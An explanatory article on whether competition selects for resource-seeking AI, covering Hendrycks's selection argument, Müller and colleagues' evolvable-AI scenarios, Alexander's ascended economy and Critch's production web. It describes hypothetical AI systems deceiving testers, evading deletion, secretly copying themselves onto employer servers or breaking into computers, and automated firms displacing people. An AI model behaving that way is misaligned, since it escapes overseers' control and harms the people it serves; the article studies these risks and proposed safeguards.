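# Whether competition selects for resource-seeking AI, and whether that displaces humans

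## How competition can select among AI systems

Selection among AI systems occurs when the kinds and numbers of systems change because some versions last longer or leave more copies than others. The idea comes from evolutionary biology, and economics has its own version. Some writers on AI risk, including Dan Hendrycks, argue from this that open competition will favour AI systems that gather computing power, energy, land and money for themselves, and that an economy full of such systems will eventually stop serving people. Critics reply that people decide which systems to copy, or that looking after people takes too few resources for competition to eliminate it.

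People often conflate three claims in this dispute. The first is that selection happens among AI systems. The second is that it favours resource-seeking, meaning a lasting tendency to acquire compute (processing capacity), energy, land or money beyond what the present task needs. The third is that resource-seeking displaces people, so that they lose income, control or living conditions to AI systems. Each claim can be true without the next. Competition among chatbots might select strongly for politeness but not for resource-seeking, and a firm that acquires every resource it can might still treat its customers well.

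### The three conditions

Biologists usually take the conditions for selection from *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970), which reduces Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals differ (variation), the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce in a given environment (differential propagation), and the offspring of individuals that do well tend to do well themselves (heredity). The population evolves while all three hold.

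For selection to occur, inheritance can be genetic or cultural, since only the correlation between parent and offspring matters. Resources don't have to be scarce either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster. Which variants do best depends on the environment. Lewontin gives an example from test-tube experiments on RNA, a molecule that an enzyme can copy. When the experimenters added a chemical that slows copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary molecule every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

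The three principles don't mention living things, so they can apply to AI systems too. Here, the variants are copyable versions of a system that differ in their weights (the numbers learned in training), prompt (standing instructions) or configuration.

Variants of AI systems are easy to find. Developers make them by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, or by rewriting a prompt, which takes almost no effort. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and traced which models descend from which. One IBM model had 146 descendants across five generations.

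In the same data, models from one family resembled each other more than random pairs did, which is evidence of heredity. But two fine-tunes of the same parent were, on average, more alike than a parent and its fine-tune. Rare, random copying errors would not produce that pattern. It fits developers changing models quickly and in a common direction, for instance towards English and permissive licences. Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata and documentation, not their behaviour, so the results don't show whether models would inherit a tendency to acquire resources.

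Heredity in AI can also be much more exact or much looser than in biology. A copied file of weights is identical to the original, while distillation, in which developers train a new model on an older one's outputs, passes on behaviour without the weights. Later models can inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this Lamarckian evolution and distinguishes it from Darwinian evolution, which is selection among existing variants. Lewontin's principles allow for both. But directed change can shift a population without any selection. If every developer retrains its models for English, the population shifts towards English even though no model has been copied more than another, so a trend in how AI systems behave is not enough to show selection.

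For AI, differential propagation mostly means deployment and retirement. Companies release some models to millions of users, withdraw others, and build successors from the ones that did well. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) formalizes this process, treating whole trained models as organisms and fine-tuning, distillation and next-generation training as reproduction. In this account, training within a single run is not selection because it corresponds to one organism growing up. A population of models is Darwinian if descendants inherit substantial structure, lineages vary through those inherited changes, and developers are more likely to keep, copy or build on a lineage the better the whole model performs in use.

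Predicting where such a population ends up requires stronger assumptions. A variant's success must not depend much on which other variants are around, the tasks must stay roughly the same for a while, and engineers must not change the goal. Dalla Riva finds these assumptions more plausible in small laboratory populations than in commercial markets. The worry is about markets, so this is a serious restriction, though it limits forecasts of the outcome more than the claim that some selection occurs.

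Two recent experiments show that AI systems can have variation and inheritance without selection. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a small language model that copies itself and passes on variations. The experimenters had not yet observed selection, because the model already copied itself too well to show any improvement. To study selection, they had to deliberately build a model that copied itself poorly. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a market with all three conditions, in which twenty AI agents answered arithmetic problems for pay. The agents differed only in their prompts. When one went bankrupt, it was replaced by an agent with a mutated copy of a successful agent's prompt. For comparison, the experimenters also ran a version that kept variation and inheritance but eliminated selection by removing agents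 and choosing parents at random.

### Selection among firms

Economists reached a similar idea by asking why firms behave as if they maximised profit when their managers lack the information to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, answered that competition removes firms that lose money and leaves the profitable ones, whatever their managers intended. Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, even though no traveller chose that road for its petrol.

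Another example in the same article is closer to the AI question. Wages rise, and every businessman in a survey says that he does not adjust his workforce in response. The economy can still shift towards machinery, because firms that happened to use less labour relative to capital now have lower costs than their competitors, and more of them survive. The average firm ends up employing fewer people per machine. An industry could come to rely on AI in the same way, even if no manager chose to replace staff.

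Alchian compared economic competition to biological evolution, with imitation corresponding to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to natural selection. Success is relative, so the best competitor wins even if none of them tries hard. Luck also matters a good deal. Suppose two million Parisians paired off and tossed coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stopped when the winner of the first toss was level with the other player again. After ten years, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing. A long-lived firm or AI system may likewise have survived by luck alone.

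Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, turned the idea into simulations. The firms in them seek profit but do not maximise it. They follow decision rules, search for better methods when they can, and copy one another. A firm that earns more can reinvest more in growth, and its methods spread as it grows. The most profitable firms therefore tend to drive out the rest, and success makes further success more likely. An industry of equal-sized firms often becomes concentrated as a result, though less so where firms mostly imitate.

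*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews the later theory and finds that competition selects reliably only under particular conditions. In Winter and Nelson's model, prices are fixed and every firm can use the same technology, which guarantees that one kind of firm is fittest. If prices instead respond to which firms are in the market, the ranking of firms can keep changing, and inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones. Outside investors with mistaken expectations can also keep a badly run firm going for as long as their wealth lasts. Finally, selection can only act on behaviour that some firm already shows.

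According to that survey, a firm that maximises expected profit for its owners pays out everything above a certain reserve as dividends. Because its reserve is capped, it will eventually meet a run of losses it can't survive, so the payout rule that makes owners richest doesn't keep the firm alive longest. How much a firm keeps and how much it hands to people can therefore affect its survival independently of how good it is at its business.

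### How fast a small advantage spreads

The replicator rule describes how fast a variant spreads. If a variant has share p of the population and its numbers grow by a factor 1 + s relative to everything else in each round, its share in the next round is p(1 + s) / (1 + ps). Equivalently, the ratio of the variant to all the others, p / (1 − p), is multiplied by 1 + s every round.

If a variant starts at 1% of the population and has a 5% growth advantage, its ratio to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.05 each round. It makes up half the population when 1.05^n = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 rounds. Its share grows slowly at first, reaching only about 10% after 50 rounds, but it reaches 99% after about 188. With a 1% advantage, the variant takes roughly 460 rounds to reach half the population, and with a 50% advantage it takes about 11.

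How long this takes depends on the length of a round. Ninety-four rounds take 94 years if each is a yearly model release, but about four days if each is an hourly reshuffle of prompts in an automated market. The rule assumes that the advantage stays constant and that the population is large enough for luck to average out, and either assumption can fail.

A variant can lose share while still growing in number. Suppose the older variant in the example grows by 2% a round. By the time it loses its majority, there are more than six times as many copies of it as at the start. The same distinction between relative and absolute loss applies to people in an economy where AI grows faster than they do.

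### Where resource-seeking could come from

The replicator rule does not specify which traits bring an advantage. An AI system might come to seek resources for three different reasons, only one of which involves selection.

The simplest reason an AI system might seek resources is that its owner tells it to. A company can give an agent a standing instruction to expand capacity and buy up supply, whatever task the agent is working on. The agent then seeks resources because the company wants them, and it stops if the company changes the instruction.

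Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an agent reason to acquire resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro put the idea forward in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. An agent that wants to cure a disease and an agent that wants to make paperclips can both use more money and compute, and neither is likely to achieve its goal if someone switches it off. This reasoning doesn't depend on competition, so it would apply even to a single AI system with no rivals.

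Philosophers disagree about how far agents would seek power by default. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the claim precise by imagining an agent with random goals, so that no outcome is favoured in advance. The agent must choose between a path that leads to outcome A and one that leaves both B and C open. Each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so it will take the path with more options two times in three. Tarsney concludes that the claim has some truth but may predict little, because one often cannot tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a real chance of near-total power. Gallow and Thorstad are more doubtful, and argue that existing arguments do not establish that most goals would lead an agent to seek power.

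All of this assumes an agent that reasons well about means and ends. Some writers expect competition to favor such agents by eliminating irrational ones. Economic research only partly supports this expectation. Blume and Easley describe asset markets in which rational investors lose out to investors who follow rules inconsistent with rational choice but whose share of the wealth grows faster.

The remaining source of resource-seeking is selection itself, which doesn't require anyone to order or plan it. For example, a purchasing agent might habitually rent more server time than its jobs need. If the spare capacity happens to let it take on extra work and bring in good revenue, the firm would copy it. After enough rounds of copying, most purchasing agents would over-rent. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, the population adapted even though the agents did not know the payment rule, got no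 feedback and had no memory.

The sources of resource-seeking differ in the evidence and remedies they require. An agent that takes extra compute in a laboratory test may be following instructions or reasoning about its goal, but the test doesn't show whether such agents would spread. Training one system to leave surplus resources alone fixes that system, but if taking them gives a competitive advantage, a variant that does so can still appear elsewhere and outgrow the trained one. The sources can also combine, as when owners who order their systems to accumulate resources end up with the largest firms.

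Selection can favour AI systems that acquire more resources while using fewer. In one of Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, an agent earned 100 units for each answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it wrote. An agent that wrote 300 tokens per answer, about the starting average, lost 200 units a round and used up its opening balance of 1,000 in five rounds. An agent that wrote 90 made a profit of 10 units a round, so the frugal agents accumulated money. A market that charges for compute may therefore favour systems that use little of it, but this doesn't show how much those systems would try to own.

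### The links of the argument

The full argument is that competition leads to selection, selection to resource-seeking, resource-seeking to neglect of customers, and that neglect to harm. It does not assume that anyone intends harm. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class dangers of this kind as systemic because they can arise from interactions among many systems, even if no single system behaves badly. The argument depends on every one of the following steps, and a person can accept the early ones and reject the later ones.

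1. Competition leads to selection. AI systems or AI-run firms have to differ in ways that their successors inherit, and results have to decide which ones persist. This step is weak wherever owners redesign their systems faster than selection can sort them.
2. Selection favours resource-seeking. Acquiring more than the task needs has to raise a variant's share of the population. If idle capacity is costly, or if buyers avoid systems that behave this way, it may lower it.
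3. Resource-seeking systems come to neglect their customers. Their income has to go into further growth, or into trade with other automated firms, at the expense of things that people want. A firm whose revenue still comes from human buyers cannot easily do that.
4. Neglect does harm. People might end up with a smaller share of a much larger economy and still live better than before, which is a relative loss. The loss becomes absolute if automated firms outbid them for land and power, or foul the air they breathe.

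## The argument that selection favours AI systems that gather resources for themselves

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, set out the biological version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Its two premises are that competition will let natural selection shape AI systems more than their designers do, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both hold, the most influential AI systems will be selfish, because any unselfish ones that developers build will lose out.

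The selection argument differs from instrumental convergence because it doesn't require an AI system to reason about means and ends. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich also distinguish the two arguments in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They object to the selection argument, and argue that people domesticate AI and choose its traits.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" roughly as biologists do. Behaviour is selfish if it spreads the agent's own information (genes for an animal, weights and code for an AI system), often at the expense of others. The agent need not intend this. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. Similarly, an AI system that automates a task and puts someone out of work is often behaving selfishly, whatever its goal. This definition is much broader than resource-seeking,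 since it also covers an AI companion so charming that nobody will delete it, even if the companion never acquires any resources.

### How competition weakens human screening

Hendrycks illustrates the argument with a scenario that begins with AI agents doing office work such as drafting emails. Companies adapt the agents to their needs and give them goals, such as designing the next car model, and constraints, such as "don't break the law". Some less responsible companies loosen this constraint to "don't get caught breaking the law".

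Supervisors check the agents' work carefully at first, but stop after months without a correction. A company whose agent has produced good advertisements for a year no longer writes detailed briefs and just asks for another campaign. So that agents can carry out such open-ended tasks, companies give them bank accounts, control over other AI systems, and the power to hire and fire. Companies that withhold these powers lose business to competitors that grant them.

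Agents with looser constraints do better because they have more options. An agent that can break the law may rarely do so, but it gains an advantage whenever a violation would be profitable and go unnoticed. Other companies then copy the successful agents. Eventually AI systems develop their own successors, and the ones least bound by their original programming change fastest.

Each manager in the scenario makes a defensible decision to save time or keep up with a rival. Together, these decisions lead people to stop rejecting variants they would not have wanted, even though nobody in the scenario wants a selfish AI system.

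Hendrycks points to the history of AI as evidence that this is already happening. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules of the game alone, and language models picked up abilities that their developers had not anticipated. Each step improved performance and made the systems harder to understand. This history supports only part of the premise, because a system that is hard to inspect is harder to screen but not necessarily more selfish.

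Military competition could have a stronger effect. Hendrycks imagines commanders who are certain they will lose the war unless they give their AI weapons more autonomy, which they think carries a 10% chance of losing control of the weapons. They might well accept that risk. If both sides do, and the risks are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one side loses control.

Careful screening can also fail. Volkswagen installed software that lowered its cars' emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. An AI system that can tell when it is being tested could behave the same way, so testers would approve a variant they meant to reject.

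One objection is that people still do the selecting. Hendrycks replies that a choice made under competitive pressure is itself a form of natural selection, and that nearly all industrial AI development therefore already proceeds by natural selection. This makes the first premise easier to accept but less alarming, because natural selection then includes customers buying whichever assistant serves them best, which favours good service. The argument then depends mostly on whether selfish systems spread faster.

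### Why selfish traits would spread

Hendrycks argues that AI meets Lewontin's three conditions. There will be many different AI agents because armies, companies and private users want different things. Later systems will resemble earlier ones because developers copy and modify existing models, and AI systems can imitate one another (Hendrycks, 2024, *Introduction to ML Safety*). Some variants will spread more than others because they are more accurate, cheaper or harder to remove.

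But these conditions don't determine which traits spread. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is how much of the trait a system has, w is the number of copies it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The covariance term measures selection, and is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. The expectation term measures how copies differ from their parents, for instance because developers have retrained them.

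Suppose half the agents in a market rent ten spare servers each and the rest rent none, for an average of five. If each renter leaves 1.2 copies and each of the others leaves 1.0, the average rises to 5.45 in the next round. Now suppose developers also retrain every copy of a renter to rent only nine servers. The average falls to 4.91, although selection still favours renting. Hendrycks's argument therefore holds only if selfish systems leave more copies, by a large enough margin to outweigh whatever developers do to correct them.

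Hendrycks gives several reasons to expect selection to favour AI systems that gather resources for themselves. A company is more likely to keep a system that is tightly integrated into its operations than one it can easily remove. Buyers may adopt a system that only appears useful. Deception can help a system pass inspection. These mechanisms are plausible, but Hendrycks doesn't estimate how large their effects are compared with those of price or reliability.

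Evolution has also produced much cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether the same mechanisms would protect people. Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer, and people may eventually have little to offer a far more capable AI system. Kin selection favours helping a relative when the benefit, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the loss to the helper, and AI systems would be much more closely related to one another than to people. Group selection favours groups that work well together, and groups made up only of AI systems might outperform mixed ones. All three mechanisms could lead AI systems to cooperate with each other but not with people.

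### Where resources enter Hendrycks's argument

Resource acquisition comes into the paper in three places, each with a different kind of support.

- Hendrycks derives it from usefulness. An agent with more influence and resources can achieve its creator's goals better, so people adopt it more widely. This is instrumental convergence with a market added, and it works only while the creator benefits from what the agent gathers.
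- Elsewhere, the ability to acquire resources appears in a list of harmful features that might give some agents an edge. Hendrycks offers no separate derivation for it there.
- An appendix describes AI agents as improving their fitness so as to use more free energy, or to have their information fill more of space and time. Here, gathering resources is close to being part of what fitness means.

According to the same appendix, selfishness does not entail power-seeking, because an agent that hoards everything may do worse than one that gives some of its resources to its offspring. Whether hoarding helps an agent depends on the environment. The paper gives reasons why selection could favour resource-seeking, but does not show that selection generally will.

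*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. Selection for selfish traits therefore harms people by definition, but that doesn't show whether resource-seeking systems would in fact harm them.

The argument also moves between selection among AI systems and selection among the firms that use them. Hendrycks compares a company that refuses to use AI to a clothing company that insists on manual looms. Such a company would lose to its competitors, so selection among firms favours automation, but it doesn't follow that the winning firms would use selfish AI.

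The two kinds of selection can work against each other. An agent that secretly uses its employer's servers to run extra copies of itself becomes more numerous inside the company, but the company pays for computing that earns nothing, so its costs are higher than its rivals'. If the copies double every week and competitors take years to win away customers, the agent can fill the servers long before the company loses much business. If managers check server use every day, the copying may never get started. Hendrycks gives a biological example: gut bacteria help their host digest food, but some multiply out of control when antibiotics kill their competitors.

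Selection among firms could also favour resource-seeking when no AI is selfish. A company that puts all its profits into new data centres may outgrow one that pays them to shareholders, even if its AI agents do exactly what its owners ask. Making those agents more obedient would not change the company's behaviour.

### The breeder and ecosystem scenarios

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, make a related argument in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026). They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Their analysis is built on this distinction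 between artificial and natural selection, which Hendrycks considers unhelpful.

Researchers already commonly breed AI systems. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes several of the paper's examples, including Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which improve prompts through repeated variation and selection. Another, AutoML-Zero, started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered core ideas of machine learning. In each case, researchers chose the test used for selection and decided what to do with the prompts or programs that performed best.

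The main evidence for the ecosystem scenario comes from digital evolution. More than 30 years ago, Tom Ray created Tierra, a world of self-copying computer programs that competed for memory and processor time. Ray gave the programs no goal. Parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and used their neighbours' resources instead. The hosts evolved resistance, and new parasites then exploited the earlier parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them. Avida, a later system, kept each program in its own protected memory and rewarded it for solving logic problems. In Avida, conflict between hosts and parasites repeatedly led to more complex programs.

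These experiments show that exploitation can evolve in very simple programs without anyone designing it. They are weaker evidence about companies' AI systems. Ray's programs could copy themselves from the start, and no customer could reject them. The parasites also succeeded by doing less work themselves and taking what they needed from others, rather than by accumulating as much as possible.

### Why breeding might fail

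Müller and colleagues consider the breeder scenario less dangerous, but not safe. Farmers have bred animals for milk or a calm temperament, neither of which makes an animal better at escaping, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive them. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help a system evade that control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

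Selection could favour evasive systems quickly. Suppose operators delete 99% of the unauthorised copies of an ordinary system in each round, but only 90% of the copies of a slightly evasive one. Each evasive copy is then ten times as likely to survive. If both systems copy themselves equally often, an evasive variant that starts as one in a million will be as common as the ordinary one after six rounds.

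But each surviving evasive system has to make ten copies per round to keep its numbers steady. If it makes only five, both variants die out. Control therefore doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it removes copies faster than the best evader can make them. That is hard to sustain against something that adapts. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) notes that smallpox is the only human infectious disease people have eradicated.

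Breeders also have trouble detecting rare failures. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that developers of increasingly complex systems will have to judge them by their behaviour, only some of which they can test. If a variant passes 3,000 independent tests without a disaster, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, or about a thousand failures in a million jobs.

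Finally, AI systems can inherit what earlier ones learned. Developers can store an improvement in an adapter (a small add-on to a model's weights) and reuse it, or they can merge two models. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* suggests that a language model could also work out which function it needs to survive, find code that performs it, and incorporate that code without waiting for a lucky mutation, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. Such inheritance would speed up evolution in either scenario, but when people choose the improvements, it also gives them more influence than ordinary breeders have.

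### Resources as a consequence of copying

Müller and colleagues make a simpler argument about resources than Hendrycks does. People and AI systems use the same supplies, which TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* lists as energy, computing power and data. According to the institute's statement, a system that copies itself efficiently will therefore eventually divert resources that people need to survive.

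Even if no individual AI system seeks resources and each uses little, total use grows with the number of copies, because every copy needs hardware and electricity. If the number of copies doubles every month, halving the power each one needs delays reaching any given total by only one month. The paper compares the unintended harm from such growth to that done by cyanobacteria, the microbes whose photosynthesis filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the Earth hostile to earlier life.

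The conclusion follows from the assumption that copying continues until supplies run short. If an AI system runs only when customers pay for it, demand limits the number of copies instead. To grow beyond that limit, the system would have to earn money in some other way, steal computing power, or persuade its owner to pay for idle copies.

### What already holds and what is a forecast

The authors treat some of their premises as established and others as predictions.

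| Premise | Hendrycks (2023) | Müller and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems vary and inherit traits | Inheritance already holds; variation is likely | Already holds in an early form |
| People are losing control over what AI systems become | Already under way | Likely if developers keep selecting for intelligence |
| AI systems copy themselves without permission | Forecast | Already shown, though not as a result of evolution |
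| Selection runs outside human control | Forecast | Forecast, possibly soon |
| AI systems take resources that people need | Forecast | Forecast |

Evidence since 2023 has strengthened the first premise most. Laufer and colleagues' family tree of models leaves little doubt that AI systems vary and that related ones resemble each other.

Developers have also begun to let AI systems do more of the work of improving themselves. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026), the major laboratories are investing heavily in agents that refine their own prompts, memory and tools, and sometimes their weights. Most of these self-improvement loops level off quickly, though. A lineage that stops improving after a few rounds can still undergo selection, but there is less variation to select from.

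The April paper said that known agents were not capable of full self-replication and that people still provided the maintenance AI systems need. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they broke into computers to make unauthorised copies. These experiments make the ecosystem scenario easier to imagine, since a system that can break into a machine may be able to get computing power without paying for it. But a system copying itself once does not create a population under selection, let alone one in which copies that gather more resources leave more descendants.

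### The proposed remedies

Hendrycks proposes changes to AI systems' goals, their inner workings and the institutions around them. The goals could come from a "moral parliament", a simulated debate in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true. An artificial conscience, a separate module inside the agent, could block harmful actions. Researchers could also learn to read a model's inner workings and look for hidden plans.

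By Hendrycks's own argument, these measures are not enough if a rival can gain an advantage by omitting them. A conscience makes an agent safer, but it also rules out some profitable actions. Institutions could change which agents succeed, and Hendrycks suggests an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems that, with human help, restrains any member or outsider that tries to dominate. The coalition would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if it turned against people. The paper ends by recommending more safety research, withholding legal rights from AI systems for several decades, and international cooperation to remove the competitive pressure.

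Müller and colleagues focus on keeping AI reproduction under central human control, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research statement says must be absolute and complete. The Brighter Side of News reports more modest specific measures. People would have to approve any deployment or self-hosting by an AI system, reviewers would check where adapters and merged models came from, and routine tests would make deception a disadvantage. Müller and colleagues defend acting before the danger is certain by citing the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

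A regulator would still need to know when breeding has turned into an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking an AI deployment for five properties:

- it can create new instances of itself;
- its prompts, memories, code or other features persist in later versions;
- it has ways of producing variation, such as rewriting or merging;
- rewards, sales or the evasion of controls determine which versions last;
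- it has access to the outside world, for example through cloud services or robots.

Developers of high-impact agents would keep records of each system's ancestry, and agents would not be allowed to acquire cloud computing on their own. The second rule directly targets resource acquisition, and cloud providers could help enforce it by checking who pays for each account.

Such rules are hardest to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues cite these decentralised models as one reason to take the ecosystem scenario seriously. Ancestry records would cover developers who agreed to keep them, but not someone running a modified copy on private hardware.

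## The argument that automated markets drift away from human customers

The economic version of the argument applies even if no AI system is selfish, each system does the job its owner gave it, and every firm sells to whoever pays. As firms automate, more of their buyers are other automated firms, and the economy might end up growing while supplying people with very little. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander called the result an ascended economy, in which firms, workers and investors are all automated and the economy no longer serves human wants.

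### The battery company

*Ascended Economy?* (Alexander, 2016) begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes that technology will improve people's lives, the workers need to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football practice. The company exists to make a profit, but the profit serves these other purposes.

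Then the company replaces these people with an algorithm that designs the batteries, robots that build them, and a superintelligent program that runs the business. Each change raises profits, so a board acting for the shareholders would approve all of them. After that, only the shareholders and the car buyers still connect the company to anything people want.

An automated venture capital fund then replaces the company's human owners, and the company switches from serving human customers to making batteries for lorries that carry raw materials between other automated firms. If this happens everywhere, automated banks lend to automated companies that supply other automated companies. Such an economy could open mines, lay railways and perhaps travel to other planets for more raw materials, growing quickly without benefiting anyone.

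Some of these replacements are easier to believe than others. Robots had already taken over many factory jobs by 2016. Alexander gives a competitive reason for replacing investors. Hedge fund managers keep part of the returns, so a fund that runs without them can leave more for its clients. But the clients still own the money. There is no comparable reason for the car buyers to disappear, and Alexander just asks the reader to imagine that they have.

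Alexander had first sketched the idea in *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016), about economist Robin Hanson's book on an economy of copied human minds. Hanson's reply, *Alexander on Age of Em* (2016), quotes Alexander's observation that most consumers already aren't individuals. That is a weak sign of drift, because a steel mill that sells only to carmakers still depends on people buying cars.

### Two companies that need only each other

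To show how a market could continue without human customers, Alexander imagines a company that uses mining robots to produce steel and another that uses steel to build mining robots. Each accepts either money or the other's product, provided the product is cheap enough. The two could trade indefinitely and fill the universe with steel and mining robots, even if nobody else wanted either.

Such a loop grows only if each robot produces more than it takes to build. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and produces 12 tonnes before it wears out. Each generation of robots is then 1.2 times as large as the last, and after 38 generations there are about a thousand times as many. If a robot produces only 9 tonnes, the loop shrinks to nothing.

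The two companies would also need electricity, land and spare parts. If their suppliers want money to spend on things people make or own, the companies have to sell something to outsiders. A loop is therefore closed only if its members produce everything they use up, and that takes far more than two firms. Alexander doesn't claim to know whether a real economy could produce a closed loop, but points out that one might be enough.

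A real but much simpler loop arose by accident on Amazon. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) describes two sellers of an out-of-print book on fly genetics. One seller's program set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other's program set its price at 127% of the first's. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.27, enough to raise a price from $106 to more than $23 million in about 52 rounds. On 18 April 2011 the price reached $23,698,655.93. One seller noticed and cut it to $106.23. The rival program promptly set its price at $134.97, and five days later the price was up to $237.19.

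Nobody planned this loop, and it started again as soon as someone stopped it. But it used no paper, ink or fuel. A loop involving steel and robots would need physical inputs in every round, so it would be harder to start by accident, and someone would be billed for those inputs.

### Alexander's own doubts

Much of Alexander's essay consists of objections to the idea. In a world with people but no companies, the first company has to sell to people, because there are no other customers. The second can sell to people or to the first company, and so on, so every company serves human demand directly or indirectly. A rich person could pay to set up a closed loop of companies that sell only to each other, but would have little reason to. Companies can also own one another, but people put up the original money, so people should be the ultimate shareholders. Alexander is unsure about this last point,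 which matters only if owners still control their companies.

The remaining possibility is that markets drift away from people by accident. This could happen through a loop like the one between the steel and robot companies, or through small errors that add up. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the people it ultimately serves, and each layer is slightly off from what its own customers want, the mine's output could end up far from anything people need. If each layer passes on 99% of what matters to people, 37% is left after a hundred layers. At 95% per layer, less than 1% is left.

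This calculation assumes that errors always add up and are never corrected. But a company loses sales when customers don't want its product, so a market provides some correction at every layer. Alexander's best example of activity that serves no obvious need is a plan some traders were considering for floating platforms midway between New York and London, to exploit the time a signal takes to cross the Atlantic. This isn't really an error of the kind the calculation assumes, because the platforms would do what the traders wanted. They might still add nothing to what everyone else has, and Alexander doesn't know how much of an economy can consist of such things.

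People might also create non-human buyers on purpose. A philanthropist could endow an automated charity that pays for mathematical research forever. Alexander thinks such entities would do little harm if they held 0.1% of the money, since people would still direct the rest. But that share could grow. By the replicator rule, a fund that kept growing 5% a year faster than everyone else's wealth, after paying for its research, would go from 0.1% to half of the total in about 142 years.

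Most of the harm in the essay comes from the externalities that automated companies would cause by trying to maximise shareholder value. Externalities are costs of production that fall on others and are not in the price. The companies might pave over the Amazon, for example, and look for loopholes in any law against it. A company that took its goal literally enough might even kill its shareholders while raising the value of their shares. Governments would struggle to shut down some of these companies. A ride-hailing program that took payment in bitcoin and rewarded people for hosting it could keep running after its programmer was arrested.

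This requires AI systems with badly specified goals, but it doesn't require a closed loop, and the ride-hailing program still has paying passengers. The essay therefore combines an argument about drift, in which every AI system may be obedient, with an argument about alignment, in which some are not. Alexander takes the alignment argument much more seriously.

Alexander thinks AI would probably become superintelligent in a laboratory before anyone had time to build an ascended economy around it, but would expect such an economy if AI advanced without a sudden leap. Even then, the first years might be very good, especially if governments or charities gave every citizen some shares.

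### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, explains how companies might get there. He credits Alexander's term and describes a "production web", a network of automated companies that can keep running by trading only with one another. He tells more than one version of the story, starting with 1a.

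1. Software companies sell management assistants, which study a firm's accounts, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon let the software direct their staff. Firms that don't use it fall behind.
2. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with each other. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities, together with robotic factories that can build almost anything, become a network that needs no input from outside.
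3. One of these companies develops an engineering assistant that can also upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the remaining workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
4. The network sells people a great many goods at very low prices. Its companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors lose the payment records.
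5. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Competition law doesn't help, because it asks whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods.
6. People finally realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can't live.

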